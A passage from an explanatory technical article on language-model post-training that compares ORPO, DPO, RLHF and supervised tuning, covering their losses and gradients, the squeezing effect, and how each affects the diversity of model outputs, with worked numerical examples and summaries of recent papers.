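$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $\log P$ is the average log-probability per token, so $P$ is a typical token's probability rather than the tiny probability of the whole answer. This is why ORPO can use $1-P$ where whole-answer unlikelihood could not. If $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is 0.51. Swapping the two probabilities would raise the penalty to 0.92. In the larger models $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.25, so the supervised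 term dominated the loss. ORPO needs no reference model and no separate preference stage.

ORPO's results look very good on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer beats that of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, won 48% of comparisons after supervised tuning, 51% after adding DPO, and 72% after ORPO. However, the DPO baseline may have been weak. When Hong and colleagues applied the same recipe to Llama-2, the outputs were too broken to evaluate. A fairer comparison for the best ORPO model is Zephyr-β, which other developers built from the same Mistral base model with supervised tuning and DPO. Zephyr-β won 90.6% and the ORPO model 91.4%, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points.

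### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. Rafailov and colleagues run this backwards. Given a model and a reference model, one can solve for the reward that would make the model optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

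The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. So $Z$ cancels. Writing $\hat r$ for the first term and putting it into the reward model's loss gives

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the gradient for one pair is

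$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight, which the runaway version lacked, depends on how far training has separated the two answers. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

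| Chosen answer: change in log-probability from reference | Rejected answer: same change | $\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | +10 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +10 | −10 | +2 | 0.12 |
| −20 | −70 | +5 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore counts about seven times as much as one it ranks correctly by the same margin. The ranking is measured relative to the reference model. The two models are identical when training begins, so every pair starts at 0.50, even one like the moon example, where the model gave the encyclopaedic answer twice the probability of the child-friendly one. The last row shows a different weakness. Both answers have become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of $e^{20}$, but the loss is nearly zero because the rejected one fell further.

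GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues also tuned the same supervised model further on only the chosen summaries from the same preference dataset, which brought no significant improvement. Most of DPO's benefit therefore seems to have come from the contrast with the rejected summaries.

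### Pushing down what the model has just written

RLHF has no fixed list of rejected answers, because the model writes new ones throughout training. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the update for an answer $y$ moves the parameters along

$$\big(r(x,y) - c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where the baseline $c$ is typically the average score. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.4. The average is 1.2, so the pushes are +0.8, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.8. The third answer may be perfectly decent, but it goes down because the model can usually do better.

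This formula doesn't reduce the penalty on a bad answer as the answer becomes less likely, yet it doesn't collapse like the version Le Roux and colleagues studied. Once an answer is improbable, the model rarely produces it, so training rarely lowers its probability further. DPO on a fixed dataset can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model would no longer write and may never have written.

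Subtracting a constant baseline from the scores doesn't change the average gradient when answers are fresh, as the zero-gradient result implies, but it changes the objective when they are stored. For example, if correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, a baseline of −1 changes the scores to 2 and 0, so the wrong answers no longer contribute to training, just as in filtering.

### What wrong answers add

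*Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) most directly tests whether supervised tuning can match training on human preferences, using models that answer questions about images. The model first describes an image. GPT-4 then compares the description with the dataset's annotation, looks for errors from a long list of types, and writes questions and answers that correct them. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the new data would include "Is this a travel book? Yes" and "Is this a recipe book? No". The model is then trained on the annotation and the new questions and answers with the ordinary supervised loss.

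They compared this with plain further supervised tuning and three preference methods, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 10,000 images from each of three datasets. The figures below are gains over the starting model for one dataset, LLaVA-150k, summed over the benchmarks in each group.

| Method | Traditional visual questions | Comprehension | Hallucination benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further supervised tuning | −1.8 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
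| DPO, annotation as chosen answer | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| SeVa (preference method) | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| SIMA (preference method) | +1.5 | +2.2 | +9.6 |
| Supervised tuning with corrections | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.8 |

Across the three datasets, the corrections ranked first in eight of the nine comparisons, though two of those leads were 0.2 points or less. So supervised training can use negative information if someone first rewrites it as something to imitate. The comparison isn't quite even, since GPT-4's corrections identified exactly what the model had got wrong, whereas a preference pair shows only that one description is worse. Zhu and colleagues also found that preference training was more effective at making the very worst responses rarer.

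Some work on mathematical reasoning trains models on wrong answers alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), two Qwen models wrote solutions, and training made the wrong ones less likely and ignored the correct ones. Both models did better than before training at every number of attempts per problem up to 256, and they often matched models trained with PPO or GRPO, standard reinforcement learning methods that use both correct and wrong solutions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found similar results over three stages of training. On some unfamiliar and noisy datasets, training on wrong answers alone gave better results than standard training.

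A model can learn mathematics from wrong answers alone. When the gradient lowers the score of one option, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so probability shifts mainly to the options that were already likely. If the correct solution is among them, penalizing the wrong ones is enough. The method adds no new knowledge, and it would presumably fail on problems where every likely answer is wrong.

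An automatic checker marked the answers in these experiments, so the rejected ones were actually wrong. In a human preference pair, the rejected answer is often reasonable but lost the comparison, so there is less reason to expect that training a model only to make that answer less likely would help.

The choice of wrong answers matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write solutions that read well but reach a false conclusion. Training on these solutions beat all the baselines with three different models, while more naive choices of wrong answer often did worse than reinforcement learning without wrong answers. This fits the earlier argument that demonstrations help least with errors that closely resemble good answers. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) also removes the checker. The model is given its own attempt at a problem and writes an instruction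 designed to bring out flawed reasoning, and it is then trained to avoid that reasoning.

### The squeezing effect

Shifting probability to the model's other answers can also do harm, through what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely frees almost no probability, but it still raises the score of the model's most likely answer more than any other score. As a result, probability moves from all the other answers to the most likely one.

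Suppose the model gives four words the probabilities in the second column below, and the chosen answer uses "superb". The other columns show the effect of one step that lowers a word's probability, with a learning rate of 1, first for an unlikely word and then for the most likely one.

| Next word | Before | After pushing down "terrible" | After pushing down "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
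| superb (chosen) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| dull | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| terrible | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The probability of "terrible" could fall by at most 0.01, yet the probability of "good" rose by 0.09, mostly because "superb" and "dull" became less likely. Lowering the probability of "good" instead makes all the other words more likely.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, and this exactly cancels the squeeze at the first word where the two answers differ. The upward step changes the scores by $y_w - p$ and the downward step by $p - y_l$, so the $p$ terms cancel and only the scores of those two words change. After that word, the text before each position differs between the answers, so the pushes no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeeze for a downward push alone, in a simple classifier, and say it becomes more complicated in a full language model.

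Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest that the effect persists despite these complications. They followed supervised tuning with DPO and tracked the same kinds of answer as before. The gap between chosen and rejected answers kept widening, as DPO intends, but both became less likely, and so did every rephrasing. Probability had shifted to the model's likeliest tokens. When they took the likeliest token at each point along the chosen answer, the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, faster than that of the chosen answers had risen during supervised tuning. The likeliest tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suspect that this shift causes the repeated phrases that sometimes follow preference training.

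Several other groups have seen chosen answers become less likely under DPO, and *MaPPO* (2025) recounts one group's alternative explanation. If the chosen answers resemble samples from the reference model, their average change in log-probability is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. Some average decline is therefore unavoidable as the trained model moves away from the reference. This decline need not be harmful if the probability goes to better answers, so the rise in the favourites is more worrying than the fall in the chosen answers.

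### Remedies for squeezing

The squeeze is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, so Ren and Sutherland first tried to make rejected answers more likely by running supervised tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers. They then ran ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one tuned only on chosen answers, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six, 67% and 54%. Other answers also lost probability more slowly. Both judges found a benefit after DPO, but they disagree too much to establish how large it is.

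Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, weaken the push instead. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$, an answer averaging −1 keeps 88% of its term and one averaging −6 keeps 5%. They tested this on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the model scored 84.9 before tuning, 86.2 after supervised tuning, 84.9 after plain DPO and 89.6 with the weight. On the image descriptions of the COCO dataset, a standard caption score was 136.5 after supervised tuning, 136.9 after DPO and 142.6 with the weight.

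Some of that gain may come from the method's change to the supervised stage rather than from the weight. Zhang and colleagues say this change keeps rejected answers from becoming too unlikely, but the penalty in their formula applies when those answers are too likely. Still, they report that removing parts of the method one at a time suggested that the weight was the main cause of the gain.

*MaPPO* also reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, using prior knowledge about the answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser and keeps the same preference pairs. It attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply, and uses an established technique to steer training towards flatter regions.

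The other approach is to take the rejected answers from the model itself as it trains. Ren argues that these on-policy answers reduce the squeeze because the model usually already gives them high probability, like "good" in the table. But someone or something then has to judge each new batch, and avoiding that work was much of the appeal of DPO.

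## What one example answer teaches when many answers would do

Even a faultless demonstration can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Suppose the prompt is "write a poem about rain" and the model could write four equally good poems. If the dataset contains only the first, the loss is lowest when the model gives the other three zero probability. The title of *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (Amin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) refers to the way a model learns whichever acceptable answers happened to get into the data.

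Instruction tuning narrows a model's answers because there are so few demonstrations. With many demonstrations, the same loss can teach the model that a prompt has many good answers.

### Many demonstrations of the same prompt

Suppose a great many people each write a poem about rain. Let $P(y)$ be the share of them who write answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the model's probability for it. The average loss over all their poems, which researchers call the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

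$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)}_{\text{entropy of the human answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Training cannot change the entropy, which measures how varied the human answers are. The loss is therefore lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the model gives every answer exactly as often as people do.

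If 50% of people write a poem in rhyme, 30% in free verse and 20% as a haiku, the entropy of their choices is 1.03 nats. The table compares three models.

| Model | Rhyme | Free verse | Haiku | Average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Treats all kinds alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| Almost always rhymes | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.28 |

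The model that almost always rhymes does worst, even though rhyme is the most popular choice. With a single demonstration, $P$ puts all its probability on one text, the entropy is zero, and the best model always produces that text. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* draws the same distinction and argues that cross-entropy suits pretraining, where data are abundant, better than instruction tuning, where they are limited.

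Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested this by collecting more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as different people's answers to a survey, poems in a given form, or draws from a random distribution. They gave three pretrained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters the description of a task followed by a series of outputs, and trained them on the outputs with the ordinary loss. Each model then wrote 100 answers to each of 22 prompts whose answers a program could check. Given only a description of the task, the newly trained models produced 37 different valid answers on average. The developers' instruction-tuned versions produced 12. The original pretrained models produced 6, because most of their answers were invalid.

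The developers' versions had also gone through other training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Two variants of the experiment come closer to isolating it. When Sorensen and colleagues computed the loss only on the first output after each description, which is nearly ordinary instruction tuning, the models still produced 38 valid answers. When they trained on tasks that mostly test knowledge and ability, the models produced 13, compared with 22 after training on an equally small amount of the varied data.

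They also made only one pass over the data. On a first pass, every output is a fresh sample of what people might say, but on later passes the model can start to memorise particular outputs.

Chat models can be bad at spreading their answers across the valid options. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-13B-chat to pick a random number from one to ten, and it strongly favoured five. Mistral-7B-Instruct, asked for a random first name, chose Avery 40 times as often as the name occurs in the US population. Fine-tuning the models to spread probability over the valid answers worked, and the effect carried over to other tasks.

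### Why one answer per prompt often works

Few datasets have many answers to the same prompt. In the Writing Prompts collection, only 53 training prompts have at least 50 human stories, and *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of story writing, uses all of them.

Yet instruction tuning works very well, so this argument did not persuade Goldberg. He did add a complaint of his own, that the demonstrator's phrasing may be hard for the model to learn when it can already produce an equally good one. Instruction tuning probably works well partly because most people who ask for a poem want only one, so a model that gives everyone much the same good poem can still satisfy each of them.

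Similar prompts can also make up for missing answers. A dataset may contain "write a poem about rain" with a rhyming answer and "describe a wet afternoon in verse" with a haiku, and the model can learn from both that such requests have more than one kind of answer. Amin and colleagues analyse when this is enough. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the measured loss, as an estimate of the loss over all possible prompts and answers, is

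$$\frac{V_x}{N} + \frac{V_{y\mid x}}{NK}$$

where $V_x$ is how much the average loss differs between prompts and $V_{y\mid x}$ is how much the loss differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose both are 1 and there are 1,000 prompts. One answer each gives a variance of 0.0020, two give 0.0015 and four give 0.00125, and no number of answers can bring it below 0.0010. But 2,000 prompts with one answer each also give 0.0010. At equal cost a new prompt is always worth more than a second answer to an old one. Extra answers pay off when they are much cheaper than prompts, as they are when a model writes them.

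Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one answer per prompt and then with two. The second answer cut the loss on unseen answers by 10.1% for competitive programming problems, where answers to the same problem varied most relative to the differences between problems. For three collections of instructions and conversations, it cut the loss by between 1.3% and 2.6%. These figures measure how well the model predicts other answers, not how much people like the answers it writes.

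They also trained on four paraphrases of each prompt, each with a different answer. The loss was 1.616, about the same as the 1.622 from one prompt with four answers and lower than the 1.691 from one prompt with one answer, so paraphrases can stand in for extra answers. Four paraphrases with nearly identical answers already reached 1.630, so most of the improvement did not depend on varied answers.

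Extra answers don't always help. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, found that training on three reference answers instead of one brought small gains on some mathematics problems, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. They suspect that the different answers pull the model in conflicting directions. A test with one correct answer per question is also unlikely to reveal the benefits of training on varied answers.

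### How much variety instruction tuning removes

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases. Tuning raised Mistral-12B's overlap from 11.4 to 22.5 on short story continuations and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short writing instructions. Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on stories. That model had already been through its developer's post-training and kept trying to reason step by step.

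Answer quality, as judged by another language model, improved in all 12 comparisons. Some of the lost variety was therefore probably unwanted, since a pretrained model can score well on diversity by going off topic in a different way each time. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* reports a much smaller loss of variety when the pretrained model is first given five worked examples, which keep it on task. On a similar measure, where higher means more varied, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73.6 to 71.1.

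The prompt's format also affects these comparisons. *The Price of Format* (2025) shows that a tuned model's answers vary less with a full chat template than with a simpler prompt, so a test that uses the template only for the tuned model will overstate how much training reduces variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They had each version write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Supervised tuning on 2.3 million answers from two teacher models removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity. The developers then tuned this narrowed model on 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, and its diversity rose to 38% below the pretrained model's. The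 supervised training loss therefore does not always make answers less varied. The second dataset also left out the teachers' reasoning, so the wider range of sources may not fully explain the increase.

### Losses that keep more variety

A developer with only one answer per prompt can change the loss instead. Ordinary tuning moves each token's score by $y_i - p_i$. GEM, the method that *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* introduces, replaces $p_i$ with a sharpened version of the model's own probabilities:

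$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in RLHF. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. Ordinary tuning pushes their scores apart by 0.1 each. With $\beta = 0.7$, GEM pushes them by only 0.04 each, so training slows while the alternative is still fairly likely. With a single demonstration, the loss is still lowest when that text has all the probability, but GEM approaches this point more slowly.

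On Llama-3.1-8B, the extra variety from GEM helped only when there was a way to choose among several answers. Single answers were about as good as with ordinary tuning, with win rates against GPT-4's answers of 24.9% for GEM and 24.5% for ordinary tuning, as estimated by a reward model. When the reward model picked the best of 32 answers, the rates were 50.4% and 47.3%. In a programming test, the share of problems solved within 100 attempts was 82.5% with GEM, up from 75.5% with ordinary tuning.

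Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to ordinary tuning applied to the sharpened probabilities. They combine it with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, and call the result TOFU. The table shows their results for Mistral-12B on the short writing instructions, with quality scored out of 5. λ-PR, another method, ignores tokens once the model predicts them well enough.

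| Training | Overlap between answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary supervised tuning | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU removes most of the added overlap for a small drop in quality, whereas λ-PR gets its variety by writing badly.

A bonus for entropy at every token has the same weakness as λ-PR. It pushes hardest on tokens with almost no probability, most of which make no sense in context. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* reproduces an answer about Atlantis with meaningless fragments in the middle of its sentences. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a uniform bonus made a model less certain without helping it solve more problems within 32 attempts.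 *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) applies the bonus only to selected tokens. After reinforcement learning, the two models tuned this way scored an average of 2.06 and 1.20 points higher across eight mathematics benchmarks than models that had started from ordinary tuning.

### Copying weak demonstrations

More demonstrations do not help if some of them are bad. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the loss falls when a model gives more probability to any human demonstration, including a poor one. If one rain poem in five is bad, the model with the lowest loss also writes a bad poem one time in five. If we count only whether each poem is good or bad, that model's average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.93 for a model that writes a bad poem one time in a hundred. More training would therefore make the second model write bad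 poems more often.

Losses that preserve variety can add to this problem. Training with GEM at $\beta = 0.7$ until the loss reached its minimum would raise the share of doggerel from 20% to 27%, because the method makes every rare kind of answer more common. Lowering the sampling temperature has the opposite effect. If a single word choice decides between a good poem and doggerel, a temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the share of doggerel from 20% to 6%. But a lower temperature favours whatever is common, so it would increase the share of poor answers if most of the demonstrations were poor.

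Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Labelers gave the top mark for overall quality to 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from a supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters. Copying the human summaries would produce similar rates, but the match may be partly luck because the model always chose its most likely next word instead of sampling. A model of the same size trained on human preferences got the top mark 45% of the time.

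A developer can also remove weak demonstrations before training, but deciding which ones are weak already requires someone to judge which answers are better.

### Trivial and serious errors

Stiennon and colleagues also raise the problem from Yang's slides that the loss treats trivial and serious errors alike. Suppose a demonstration contains ten words to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 each. One of them determines whether the answer is true, and the other nine have good synonyms. Raising the probability of the crucial word to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.68, while raising the other nine to 0.55 each lowers it by 0.86. The loss therefore falls more when the model picks up a little of the demonstrator's vocabulary than when it almost stops making the false statement.

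With unlimited data and a large enough model, this would not matter, because the model would get all ten probabilities right. In practice, the model learns some things at the expense of others, and the loss determines which ones take priority.

Liu and colleagues tried to find the important words automatically. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro mark each token in a set of answers as essential or replaceable, then compared these labels with the probabilities a small pretrained model gave the tokens. Essential tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were replaceable. Their method, ProFit, therefore excludes tokens below a probability threshold from the loss. After training on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.3% across five tests with ProFit and 41.4% with ordinary tuning.

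More than half of that gap came from one test of grade-school mathematics, on which ordinary tuning had cut the pretrained model's score from 82.5% to 55.4%. ProFit's gain there came mainly from avoiding that drop. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average lead was only 0.3 points. A word may also be unlikely because it states something the model has not yet learned, and skipping such words in training makes that information harder to learn.

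Focal loss does the reverse of ProFit, giving the most weight to tokens the model predicts badly. Focal loss can improve on ordinary tuning in variety, and ProFit in accuracy. *PriFT* (2026) shows how the two aims can conflict. DFT, an earlier method that gives more weight to tokens that already have a high probability, made a mathematics model's word choices so predictable that extra attempts at a problem soon stopped helping. PriFT preserves more variety by basing its token weights on the original pretrained model's probabilities instead. All these methods use probability as a substitute for how serious an error is, although a false word can be just as likely as a true one.

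### What a comparison adds

A comparison records that one answer is better than another without making either a target to copy. If a judge prefers a haiku about rain to a limerick, the reward model learns to score the haiku higher, but it can score a sonnet just as high. The judge also reads the whole answer, so a single false word can decide the comparison, while replacing nine words with synonyms can make no difference. The preferred answer can even be better than any of the demonstrations.

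Suppose the reference model gives three good poems probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and a bad one 0.1. The reward model scores each good poem 1 and the bad one −1. With the RLHF penalty at $\beta = 1$, the best model gives the four poems probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.01. The bad poem's probability falls almost to zero, and the good poems keep their original proportions. Training on a demonstration of the first poem would have lowered the probabilities of the other two good poems along with that of the bad one.

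DPO fits this description less well, because each pair contains one particular chosen text and training pushes up that text's probability. RLHF keeps the good poems' relative probabilities only if the reward model scores them equally, which real reward models seldom do. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 0.3-point difference in score multiplies the higher-scoring poem's probability relative to the other's by about 20.

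## Whether preference training makes outputs more varied

In most experiments, preference training makes a model's answers less varied, and the RLHF objective accounts for part of the loss. One might expect preference training to leave the model with more varied answers than imitation does, because a judge who picks one poem about rain has not rejected every other good one.

### What the objective does with equally good answers

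Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising the RLHF objective amounts to minimising a single KL divergence. In symbols, the exact solution described earlier is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

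The first term on the right does not depend on the model being trained, and the second is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

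If the two answers have the same score, the exponential is 1 and their ratio does not change. Suppose instruction tuning, with its single demonstration per prompt, has left a rhyming poem 50 times as likely as an equally good haiku. RLHF with a perfect reward model would keep that ratio. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that lowering $\beta$ would not change it either, because $\beta$ only scales differences in score and these scores are equal. So even in theory, RLHF can preserve the variety that remains among good answers but cannot restore what instruction tuning removed.

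A small $\beta$ magnifies even slight differences in score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that judges prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds by $e^2$, so two answers that started out equally likely end up at about 7 to 1. The table gives the final odds for other gaps, also starting from equal odds.

| Judges who prefer the better answer | Score gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.05 |
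|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 | 3,300 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 485 million |

At $\beta = 1$ the model's odds match the odds in the judges' votes. At $\beta = 0.05$ they are those odds raised to the twentieth power, so an answer that 40% of judges prefer almost never appears. Errors in the reward model are amplified in the same way as real preferences, and at this $\beta$ a random error of 0.1 in the reward turns equal odds into 7 to 1. Real training stops short of this solution but moves the model toward it.

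GX-Chen and colleagues show that when $\beta$ is small, the optimum of the objective is usually a concentrated distribution, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used in the penalty. Even a training algorithm that worked perfectly would therefore produce one. They disagree with a common explanation for lost variety, which is that the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty allows a model to drop some of what the reference model would write with little penalty.

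### What happens without the penalty

Without the KL penalty, training maximizes only the average score. Any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces that average, so the best model gives all its probability to the top-scoring answer. If several answers tie for the top score, the model can divide its probability among them in any way, including giving it all to one, without changing the average.

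Unlike the drift into gibberish, this collapse does not depend on errors in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues stress that it would happen even with a flawless reward model and a perfect search through all possible answers. Even if one poem about rain were the best, nobody would want a model that could write only that one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only opposing a pressure that comes from the rest of the objective. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the answer that received it, which makes the target probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two answers that score 1.0 and 0.9 would then have odds of 10 to 9.

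### An early comparison with supervised tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2024) compared supervised tuning with RLHF on the same base model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The researchers trained it to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model and a $\beta$ of 0.05. For instruction following, they used models that the AlpacaFarm project had trained in much the same way. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

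The RLHF model summarised Reddit posts better than the supervised model did, and also news articles, which neither had trained on. Both models' summaries lost about the same amount of quality between Reddit posts and news articles, so the RLHF model coped no better with the change. On instructions that string several steps together, however, its performance held up much better than the supervised model's.

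To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts and the RLHF model wrote longer answers. The often-cited finding that RLHF reduces variety therefore rests mainly on summarizing Reddit posts, a task where most people want one good answer.

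They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. Across different posts, the summaries it picked were at least about as varied as the supervised model's, while the RLHF model's were slightly less varied. The reward model's scoring alone therefore does not explain why RLHF summaries of different posts sounded alike. A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied, although the exact solution for a large $\beta$ should be close to the supervised model. Presumably the training did not get close to that solution.

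### Sameness in later models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured how varied a larger model's poem continuations were at different stages of training, using a score that reaches 100% when the continuations have nothing in common. The model, Tulu-70B, scored 45.4% after pretraining, 20.8% after supervised tuning, and 10.8% after DPO. Supervised tuning lowered the score by more percentage points, but preference training then nearly halved what remained.

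Many comparisons leave out the model that has been instruction tuned but not yet trained on preferences. *The Alignment Tax*, published in 2026, compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model and grouping those with similar wording. On average, the base model gave 9.3 different answers per question and the instruct model gave 3.6. The instruct model had been through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so the drop could come from either. The questions also test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and for those a consistent answer may be an improvement.

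In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 chat models on 1,100 requests that should get many different answers, such as requests for a riddle or an African capital. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Out of ten answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8 different ones on average and GPT-4o gave 2.9. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same institution. Larger models often gave fewer different answers than smaller ones. Gemma 2 gave 5.7 with 2 billion parameters and 3.0 with 27 billion. A separate model judged which answers were different and agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, so small gaps between models are not reliable.

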